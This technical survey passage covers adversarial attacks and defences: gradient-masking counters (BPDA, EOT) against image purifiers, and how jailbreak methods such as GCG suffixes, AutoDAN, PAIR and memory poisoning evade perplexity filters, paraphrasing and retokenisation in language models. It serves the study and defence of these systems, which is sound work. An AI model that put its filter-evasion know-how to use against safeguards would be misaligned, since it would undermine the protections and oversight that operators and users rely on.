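*Stochastic gradients* occur when a preprocessor uses random numbers. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the defence will probably use a different draw the next time it runs.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur when a preprocessor runs a long loop, as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN do. The chain rule multiplies one factor for each iteration, so a hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give nearly 14,000. Gradients scaled this way are little help to an attacker choosing the next update to the image.

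In all three cases the adversarial inputs may still exist. The defence has only taken away the usual way of finding them.

### Treating the preprocessor as the identity

The designer of a preprocessor wants g(x) ≈ x, and Athalye and colleagues turned this aim against the defence. If g stays close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, the attacker can replace J_g with the derivative of the identity, which is simply 1 for each pixel with respect to itself:

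∇ₓ ℓ(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤ ℓ(f(u)), taken at u = g(x)

In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real preprocessor forward, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned image as if the preprocessor were not there.

In a two-pixel example, a preprocessor rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and the classifier computes the score s(u) = 3u₁ − 2u₂ from the rounded values, changing its label once s reaches 0.9. The image (0.52, 0.48) rounds to (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.5. Nudging either pixel by 0.001 doesn't change the rounded values, so the true gradient of the score with respect to the original pixels is zero, and ordinary gradient descent has no direction to follow.

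BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at (0.5, 0.5), which is (3, −2), so the first pixel should go up and the second down. With steps of 0.02 per pixel, the image moves to (0.54, 0.46). This still rounds to (0.5, 0.5), so the score does not change. The attacker repeats the step and reaches (0.56, 0.44), which rounds to (0.6, 0.4). The score jumps to 1.0 and the label flips, though neither pixel has moved by more than 0.04.

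BPDA is not guaranteed to work, because two functions can have similar values but very different derivatives, as rounding shows. It works here because, over any distance longer than a rounding step, the rounded value rises at about the same rate as the original. Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

For the backward pass, the attacker can use any smooth function that resembles g, not just the identity. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope. But the forward pass has to use the real g. When they used the approximation in both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

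### Averaging over the random draws

Against a random preprocessor t, the attacker needs an image that stays adversarial under draws they have not seen. A natural objective is therefore the expected loss over all possible draws. The probabilities of the draws do not depend on x, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ℓ(f(t(x)))] = E[∇ₓ ℓ(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ ℓ(f(tⱼ(x)))

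In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws k random transformations at each step, computes a gradient through each, and follows the average. Averaging mostly cancels the parts of the gradient specific to one draw, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

Attackers can easily combine BPDA and EOT. Image quilting, for example, is both random and discontinuous, so the attacker computes a BPDA gradient for each random draw and averages the gradients.

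When a defence contains a long loop, Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable. If the defence maps every image onto the output of a generator, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs z without computing a gradient through the loop.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They took the nine papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those fell completely and one partly, each under the threat model of its own paper. Four of the six were preprocessors:

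| Defence | Images | Counter-method | Accuracy under the original paper's attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | BPDA, EOT or both | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

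The original papers had considered adaptive attackers. Xie and colleagues had attacked their own resizing defence using a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed an attack using more of them as "computationally impossible". Their perturbation had overfitted to the fixed set. EOT samples new sizes and positions at every step, so it doesn't have to try all 12,528 combinations. The resulting images fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

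Guo and colleagues attributed their result to the attacker not knowing the random draws, but an attacker who knows only their distribution can average over it. They suggested to Athalye and colleagues that quilting may resist attacks better if the attacker lacks full information about the quilting process, which would be a weaker, grey-box claim.

Defense-GAN was the partial success. Athalye and colleagues first showed that its premise is wrong by finding values of z for which G(z) looks like the original digit but is misclassified. These images already lie on the generator's manifold, so a perfect version of the defence would return them unchanged and the classifier would get them wrong. The real defence, however, finds G(z) by an imprecise search, which changed these images enough that the attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. This was not a complete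 break, but the 55% accuracy that Defense-GAN kept is not reassuring, because it came from the imprecision of the search.

The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget at which most of the others fell to zero. Adding a preprocessor to adversarial training did not help. PixelDefend made no difference to an adversarially trained classifier, and a classifier adversarially trained with thermometer encoding reached 30%, worse than adversarial training alone.

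A preprocessor can also obstruct an attacker by making the loss surface rough, so that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, countered this by averaging gradients at random points around the current image. EOT does not solve this problem because it averages over the defence's random draws at a single point, and a deterministic defence has no random draws to average. One defence they attacked, Anti-Adversaries, adds a layer in front of an existing classifier. In a 100-step attack, smoothing cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.6% to 25.9%.

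### The cost of tolerating randomness

After 2018, many defenders added more randomness. One defence, BaRT, drew from 25 kinds of transformation, each with random settings, and nobody broke it for three years. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that BPDA and EOT defeated three randomised preprocessors, but that more randomness made the attacker work harder. Athalye and colleagues would not count this as robustness, because in their view a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

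Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether attackers had needed EOT. They reran earlier attacks with a single random draw per step, using smaller or more numerous steps where necessary. Against random resizing and padding, the attacks with and without EOT both succeeded every time, but the EOT attack had used 30,000 gradients (1,000 steps of 30 draws each) and the attack without EOT used 200. Against the transformations of Guo and colleagues, the attack without EOT reached 99.0% success with 1,000 gradients. Each step uses a new random draw, so an attack that moves slowly averages over many draws even without EOT.

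EOT does help once a defence is random enough. With heavy Gaussian noise on ImageNet photographs, a targeted attack using 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw each.

But a classifier makes mistakes on heavily randomised images, so the defender usually has to fine-tune it on them. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection. If fine-tuning makes f(t(x)) give the same label as f(x) for every draw of t and every x, then the defended system behaves exactly like the undefended classifier, and the same adversarial inputs fool both.

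They show the process in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is one number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean +1 or −1, depending on its class. The best classifier just reports the sign of x. The attacker can shift x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ², and the defender then repairs the damage in two stages: moving the decision boundary to match the shifted inputs, and taking a majority vote over many draws. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give:

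| System | Correct without attack | Correct answers that survive attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Boundary moved to fit the shift | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which rises when the defender adds randomness and returns to its starting value as the defender restores accuracy. cleverhans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) describes this as inducing variance to gain robustness and then removing it to recover utility. The last column shows that, out of all inputs, the randomised classifier gets fewer right under attack than the undefended one. It looks robust in the middle column only because it already misclassifies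 many of the borderline inputs that an attacker would have flipped.

The same happens with real images. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, but it also raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise at the higher levels, targeted attacks were almost impossible before fine-tuning and much more effective afterwards, though this defence kept more of its robustness than BaRT's transformations did.

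The theorem behind the toy example covers a particular linear setting, so it does not prove that every random preprocessor must fail. It does suggest that a better one would have to vary the classifier's predictions on adversarial inputs but not on normal ones. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that random preprocessing hinders an attacker who has few queries and knows little about the transformations.

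### Diffusion purification meets better gradients

Diffusion purification looked like an exception. A good denoiser returns an image close to those the classifier already handles well, so the defender can use a lot of randomness without retraining anything. In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that their method, DiffPure, achieved 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of 8/255, better than adversarial training. In their slides for *DiffBreak*, a later attack on DiffPure, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu introduce diffusion purification as "the only defense that remains robust to date".

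The standard counter-methods, BPDA and EOT, both have problems with diffusion purifiers. BPDA assumes that the purifier barely changes a clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several purifiers and found this roughly true of JPEG compression and blurring but not of diffusion, which alters the structure of clean images too. EOT needs a gradient through every denoising step, and storing the calculations for all the steps takes more memory than a GPU has.

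Nie and colleagues knew this and tested an adaptive attack. They used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurately the software solves the equation. Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. This shorter process fits in memory, so the attacker can compute its gradient directly and use it against the full defence.

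This cut DiffPure's robust accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84% with the same type of attack. BPDA had left it at 81.45%. For GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoising towards the original input to preserve its content, robust accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate. The steering itself was harmful, since GDMP kept 38.44% without it. Lee and Kim also put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier that had 69.03% robust accuracy by itself. Adding the purifier lowered this to between 53% and 58%, depending on the amount of noise.

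Later attacks used gradient checkpointing instead of the surrogate. The attacker saves only the intermediate images while the purifier runs, then works backwards through them, recomputing one denoising step at a time to get its gradient. This gives the exact gradient with modest memory use and some extra computation. *ADBM* (2024) used this method with many attack steps and random draws, and measured 45.83% for DiffPure.

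Checkpointing is easy to get slightly wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in all the earlier implementations they examined. In one case the forward and backward passes rounded the time variable differently, so they evaluated the denoiser at slightly different times. The difference was tiny at each step, but over DiffPure's usual 100 steps the error in the gradient grew as large as the gradient itself. An attack with this fault still runs, but the robust accuracy it measures is much too high.

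Purifiers that use guidance, such as GDMP, have a related fault. The input affects the output through both the noisy image and the guidance. The guidance is often a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so leaving out these derivatives removes the attacker's entire gradient signal. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote after restoring the missing derivatives.

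### How many tries count as one

A classifier that uses a random purifier can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Most early tests purified the final image once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that a single run understates the danger when an attacker can resubmit the image.

*Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposed a related purifier, takes the opposite approach. It defines the defended classifier as the average output over all random draws, and counts an attack as successful only if the average over many draws is wrong. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, follow this rule and warn that stopping at the first misclassified draw overstates the attack's success. Each approach suits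 a different kind of system. The worst of ten runs matters for a login check that lets people retry, but if a defender is able to average many runs, the evaluation should use that average.

The choice makes a large difference to the figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The classifiers and image samples vary somewhat from row to row, and every attack except the last stays within an L∞ budget of 8/255:

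| Test | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate with fewer steps | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, average of 50 runs | Exact | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of 10 runs | Exact | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, any error in 10 runs | Exact | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack, majority vote | Exact | About 3% |

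Two teams that used exact gradients and some form of averaging both arrived at about 40%. Adversarially trained classifiers in Lee and Kim's tests kept about 65% to 70% at the same budget, though against shorter attacks. The purifier from *Stochastic Security* originally scored 54.90% under BPDA, and Du and colleagues reduced a purifier of the same kind to 6.08%.

Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Its accuracy fell to about 30% to 33% when the prediction was a majority vote of eight runs, and to 12% to 21% when one wrong run out of eight counted as a failure.

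The low-frequency attack in the last row doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. It shifts whole neighbourhoods of pixels smoothly and limits the overall change with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person. Purifiers handle isolated pixel changes fairly well because the added noise swamps them, but a gradual shift across a region survives both the noise and the denoising because it resembles natural image content. DiffPure and GDMP kept between 0% and 3.13% accuracy in every test, even with majority voting. The attack falls outside DiffPure's claim, which covered only L∞ changes, but it shows that the claim implies little about other changes people would overlook. Adversarial training had the same weakness, and a system that combined DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier kept 0.78% accuracy.

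### Where the remaining robustness comes from

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purifiers rarely remove the perturbation and return something close to the original image, as their designers describe. They mostly smooth the perturbation into a weaker and more regular one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concludes that diffusion-based purifiers depend on randomness to evade the attack and cannot purify the perturbation.

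Kassis and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the manifold argument fails. It proves that averaging gradients through the whole purifier estimates the gradient of the expected loss, which is the reasoning behind EOT. They describe the attack as taking control of the denoiser's parameters and making it generate adversarial images. The parameters do not change, but they are right that the denoiser, as a neural network, has adversarial inputs of its own. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) had already reported this in earlier preprocessors, whose output under a white-box attack could contain more harmful noise than the input image.

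Some of the measured robustness may also reflect the difficulty of carrying out the attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with few diffusion steps were vulnerable, and attributed this to gradients being easier to compute through a short process. It is unclear how much of a longer process's advantage would remain against an attacker with more memory and time.

The attacks take a lot of computation. Lee and Kim used 200 steps with 20 random draws at each, or 4,000 passes through the purifier per image, and *NADD* (2026) uses the same settings on CIFAR-10. With exact gradients and 100 denoising steps per pass, that means running the denoiser 400,000 times, and about as many again to recompute the steps during backpropagation. Researchers therefore tend to test on only 256 or 512 images. Kassis and colleagues used up to 100 steps of ten draws on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory, and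 stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded. The defence is also computationally heavy, since a majority vote over ten purifier passes takes 1,000 denoiser runs to classify one image. A 4,000-pass attack takes perhaps a few hundred times as much computation as one such classification, which would not deter anyone with a serious motive.

The figures reported for new purifiers depend on which gradients their designers used to test them. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% on CIFAR-10 under a BPDA attack, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. BPDA once gave DiffPure 81.45%, so the new figure is weak evidence of robustness until somebody tries exact gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and uses a version with full gradients. In audio, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion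 Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA and EOT because exact gradients require too much computation. Its attack takes 20 steps of eight draws each, or 160 passes through the purifier, compared with Lee and Kim's 4,000.

*TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion purifiers against the low-frequency attack and found 0.0% robust accuracy for both, while its own purifier kept substantially more. So far, the result for the new purifier comes only from the paper that proposed it, as DiffPure's 70.64% did in 2022.

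## Perplexity filters that block improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that are too improbable. Its main target is the gibberish of an adversarial suffix. Developers train a language model to predict each token from the ones before it, so the same model can also calculate how probable a prompt is. This saves the filter's designers from having to build a description of ordinary text, as designers of adversarial image detectors must do for images.

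### From token probabilities to a score

The perplexity of a text with n tokens x₁ to xₙ is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the text was about as hard to predict as a series of guesses among 20 equally likely tokens.

Dividing by n is essential because it keeps the score from growing with the length of the text. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the score is 2 at any length. Without the division, a text of 100 such tokens would score 2¹⁰⁰, and the filter would mostly block long prompts. Jain and colleagues omit the division from their first formula but include it in the one that defines their filter.

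GCG suffixes have high perplexity because the algorithm chooses each token for its effect on the model's reply, and its loss has no term for fluency. Only a few of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary would read naturally at any given point, so a token chosen for some other reason is nearly always improbable.

A long prompt can hide a short run of improbable tokens. Suppose a prompt has 90 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by 10 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The average negative base-10 log probability is (90 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 1.3, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is 10^1.3, or about 20. The first 90 tokens alone would have a perplexity of 10. A threshold between 10 and 20 would block many harmless prompts.

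A windowed filter computes the same score over short stretches and uses the highest. The last ten tokens of this prompt score 10,000. Jain and colleagues cut the prompt into fixed chunks, which can split these improbable tokens. If five fall in one chunk and five in the next, each chunk scores only 10^2.5, or about 316. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sliding the window one token at a time, so one position always covers all ten.

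Either the protected model or a separate, smaller one can compute the probabilities. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that scores from different language models are not comparable, so a threshold tuned on one model can't simply be reused with another.

### Short prompts, code and typing errors

Improbable text is often harmless. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to measure a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for the same sentence with one letter typed twice. The increase is so large because a single improbable token dominates the average in a four-word sentence.

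Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured how much this matters. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and compared their GPT-2 perplexity with that of about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and all of them scored above 200 except those that still carried the algorithm's starting string, a repeated punctuation mark. Those scored below 18, because repetition is easy to predict. (Perplexity measures predictability, which is not the same as making sense.)

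Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the adversarial ones. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 to 400 to catch more attacks made the filter worse overall, even on a measure that weights catching attacks more heavily than avoiding false alarms.

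Alon and Kamfonas noticed that the ordinary prompts with huge perplexity scores were very short, whereas a suffix attack is always fairly long because it consists of a complete request plus the suffix. They trained a small classifier on perplexity and length, and it caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test set. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of ordinary text. The test was static, and Alon and Kamfonas say that perplexity would not help against an attack that produced text as fluent as a person's.

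### The 2023 test against an adaptive attacker

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before adding adversarial suffixes. The filter therefore detects only the suffix, by design. Harmful requests in plain English always pass, and the model itself has to refuse them.

On five open models, the plain filter let through at most 1% of unadapted GCG prompts, and the windowed filter let through none. But on average, the plain filter also blocked 6% of harmless instructions, and the windowed filter blocked 9%. With Guanaco, one of the five models, the windowed filter blocked 16%. If one prompt in a thousand carries an adversarial suffix, a filter that catches every suffix and blocks 6% of everything else will block about 60 harmless prompts for each attack.

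They then gave the attacker white-box access and put perplexity into the attack's loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

L_target falls as the model becomes more likely to comply, L_ppl falls as the suffix becomes more fluent, and α sets the balance between them. At α = 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Larger values of α reduced the attack's success rate below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix.

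Shortening the suffix helped the attacker up to a point. All three rows are for α = 0.1 and a ten-token window:

| Suffix length | Attack success rate, ignoring the filter | Share passing the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter succeeds even in the white-box setting, at least against the optimisers of the time. But if passing the filter and jailbreaking the model were independent, about 17% of ten-token attacks would do both, and an attacker can try more than once. Some of the successful attacks would have worked without the suffix, though, since Guanaco complied with 31% of the harmful requests without an attack.

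### Why adding a penalty worked on images and failed on text

Carlini and Wagner had defeated image detectors in much the same way, by building the detector's score into the attack's objective. Jain and colleagues expected an image optimiser to "quickly melt through" a combined objective like theirs. They attributed the difference between images and text to continuous variables and the number of degrees of freedom. An attacker can slightly raise or lower each of the 3,072 pixel values in a small CIFAR-10 photograph, whereas a suffix has perhaps 20 positions, each of which must hold a whole token.

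Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, add two reasons that come from language itself. First, changing an early word can alter the meaning of everything after it, whereas changing one pixel hardly affects what the rest of a picture shows. Second, GCG swaps one token at a time in a string of fixed length, so to get from one fluent sentence to another it would usually have to pass through versions that are not fluent, which a perplexity penalty rejects.

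The attacker's freedom to choose tokens also varies along the string. Many continuations read naturally after "by", so the attacker can pick whichever helps most, but after "by inject" almost the only natural continuation is "ing". Any other token there might help the jailbreak but would make the text read unnaturally. A penalty with one fixed weight across the whole string handles this variation badly.

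These results show that GCG was bad at finding adversarial text with low perplexity, not that such text is rare. Jain and colleagues made the same point and named better text optimisers as the most important open question. The n-gram perplexity paper later observed that perplexity filters had become an established defence, so attacks had to keep perplexity low in practice. It also noted that many jailbreak methods already enforced fluency implicitly.

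### Writing fluent text from the start

Zhu and colleagues' attack, AutoDAN, writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model writes a reply, instead of repairing a fixed string. At each position it searches for a token that is both probable there and useful to the attack. When many tokens would read naturally, it chooses among them by usefulness, and when only one would, it uses that one.

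AutoDAN's suffixes had lower perplexity than typical harmless prompts and still jailbroke the models. A perplexity threshold low enough to block them would therefore also block most ordinary prompts. When Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with perplexity penalties of various weights, it never produced suffixes that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the models.

Other attacks that look fluent are easier to catch. Mura and colleagues tested several against a sliding ten-token window, with the threshold set to block 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model:

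| Attack | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| GCG suffix | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| Evolved template | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 66.0% | 18.9% |
| TAP | 70.0% | 14.5% |
| Word substitution | 74.8% | 66.7% |

The evolved template comes from a different method also called AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to vary long, human-written jailbreak templates. On Vicuna-13B, it made the prompt nearly 50 times longer. The fluent text lowers the average, as the 90 ordinary tokens did in the example above, so the prompt has low perplexity when researchers measure it as a whole, but measuring it in windows still exposes the improbable passages.

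PAIR and TAP use a second language model to repeatedly rephrase a harmful request. They produce readable but wordy prompts, and the wordiness creates local spikes in perplexity. Both did worse against the filter than sending the request unchanged.

Mura and colleagues' own word-substitution attack replaces a few words of the request with synonyms, making the prompt only about 6% longer on Vicuna-13B. It passes the filter without minimising perplexity, because a short request with a few changed words is still a normal sentence. The attacker needs white-box access to the model's inner activations, and the attack's success depends heavily on the model. On Llama-2-7B it succeeded 10.7% of the time without the filter and 8.2% with it, so most of the protection there came from the model's own refusals.

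The 0.5% false positive rate is also specific to the 600 prompts, which came from datasets of instructions and chats. Traffic with more code or more one-word messages would probably trigger the filter more often.

An attack can get through a perplexity filter if its perplexity stays within the range of ordinary prompts. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, jailbroke models by rewording requests in obscure language. Their prompts had clearly higher perplexity than harmless queries on average, but the two distributions overlapped, so a threshold that caught the attacks would also have blocked some harmless queries.

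### Measuring uncertainty instead of surprise

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) built a test in which perplexity filters should fail. They collected 1,012 suffix attacks from five families, including GCG and AutoDAN, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with perplexity matching that of the three most fluent families. On Llama-2-7B, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC of 0.46 as a detector, slightly worse than guessing.

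That number is a poor guide to everyday traffic, because the harmless prompts were chosen to produce it. The windowed filter's result is more informative. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.74. Half the prompts in the test were attacks, so flagging every prompt would have scored 0.67.

Their alternative uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before seeing it:

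Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The detector takes the typical entropy and its spread from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It then expresses each user token's entropy as Zₜ, the number of spreads above or below typical, and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

If one token has Z = 2 and the next two have Z = −1, the total rises to 2, then falls to 1 and then to 0. A run of tokens with Z = 1 adds 1 per token, so it would cross the threshold of 43.9 used on Llama-2-7B after 44 tokens. A small rise in Z can therefore set off the alarm if it lasts, while the effect of a brief spike fades.

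Entropy is suited to detecting fluent attacks because they need places where many continuations read naturally, and entropy is high in those places. An attacker could keep to more predictable text, but would then have fewer useful tokens to choose from. The detector's F1 score on Llama-2-7B was 0.82, and 80% of its alarms came inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. Its advantage was smaller on the other models. Across the six models that Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested, the F1 gain over the best windowed filter ranged from 0.08 to 0.00. The attack methods in the benchmark predate the detector, so these scores don't measure how well it would detect an attacker who tries to keep entropy low.

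### Text planted in documents and memories

Perplexity filters can also screen text that a model reads from other sources, but human writing varies so much that altered documents can be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. *Someone Hid It* (2026) altered documents to manipulate the search component that picks material for a language model. The changes raised the documents' perplexity, but in collections of around 50,000 documents, none of the altered ones scored above the most improbable original. Most scored below the 100 most improbable originals, so a filter that removed those 100 would still have missed most of the attacks.

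Some AI agents keep a long-term memory of facts from earlier conversations, and an attacker can try to plant a false one that changes later answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, put a GPT-2 perplexity filter in front of such a memory and tried four limits. AgentPoison is an earlier attack, and the last column gives the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions during the new attack:

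| Highest perplexity allowed | AgentPoison succeeds | MemPoison succeeds | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0% | 40% | 71% |
| 100 | 0% | 66% | 78% |
| 150 | 17% | 87% | 85% |
| 200 | 39% | 88% | 86% |

Tightening the limit from 200 to 75 more than halved the new attack's success rate, but it lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points because the filter also removed useful memories. These limits are so strict that "This film is good", with its score of 137, would fail the lower two.

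### What a lenient threshold still catches

Perplexity filters still easily block raw optimised strings. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows this in a case where a model thief runs the filter. Some developers give their models a "fingerprint", a secret query with a known answer, so that they can recognise a stolen copy. One scheme finds these queries with a method based on GCG. The paper simulated a thief who refuses every query with high perplexity. The filter, which used a small language model to compute perplexity, separated 128 fingerprint queries almost perfectly from real users' messages to chatbots.

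A filter that computes perplexity with the protected model itself needs little extra computation, because the model already calculates token probabilities when it processes the prompt. The main drawback is false alarms, which a defender can reduce by setting the threshold high. Fluent attacks will pass a high threshold, but many of them would pass a strict one too. On Alon and Kamfonas' data, even a GPT-2 perplexity limit of 1,000 would have stopped nearly nine in ten of the GCG prompts.

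## Paraphrasing and other ways of rewriting a prompt

A paraphrasing defence uses a language model to reword every prompt and gives the protected model only the reworded version. Unlike a perplexity filter, it does not need to classify prompts as suspicious or safe.

Jain and colleagues modelled the paraphrasing defence on image defences that encode a picture and redraw it with a generative model. GCG tunes an adversarial suffix token by token, so changing a few tokens usually stops the suffix from working. Given a clear request followed by gibberish, a paraphraser will normally restate the request and leave out the gibberish.

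BPDA bypassed many image preprocessors by treating them as the identity function, but this approximation does not work for paraphrasing. Each pixel in a denoised image stays close to the corresponding pixel in the original, whereas a paraphrase may change every token, the length and the word order. The paraphraser also outputs discrete tokens, so gradients cannot pass directly through it.

### Restating a request in other words

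Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, as the paraphraser and capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens. They tested it on harmful requests with GCG suffixes, which they had optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco together. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Request with suffix | Same prompt, paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
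| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. On Guanaco, for example, the suffix raised the attack success rate by 65 percentage points, and paraphrasing cut that increase to 2 points. On Vicuna, paraphrasing did not make any previously failed attack succeed.

Once paraphrasing removes the adversarial suffix, the protected model still has to refuse the plain request. Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests without any attack, so removing the suffix could do almost nothing to lower that rate. The rate fell below 95% only because ChatGPT sometimes recognised a request as harmful and returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase, and Alpaca then received that refusal as its prompt.

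Jain and colleagues measured how much paraphrasing reduces performance on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. They attributed part of the loss to the paraphraser, ChatGPT, which occasionally answered an instruction instead of restating it, so that Vicuna replied by thanking the user for the information. They suspected that the loss would be greater for prompts that contain worked examples. Paraphrasing can also interfere with tasks that depend on exact wording. If a user asks a model to proofread a paragraph, the paraphraser may correct the mistakes before the model can point them out.

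### Splitting tokens without changing the words

Retokenisation is a milder defence that leaves the text unchanged but splits it into different tokens. Many language models form their tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and joins them into longer pieces using a fixed list of merges. BPE-dropout skips a random share of these merges, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing" instead of one token. The model can still read the word, but an adversarial suffix becomes a different token sequence from the one the attacker optimised.

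Jain and colleagues tried several dropout rates and found that 40% worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with:

| Model | With suffix, normal tokens | With suffix, 40% dropout | No suffix, normal tokens | No suffix, 40% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

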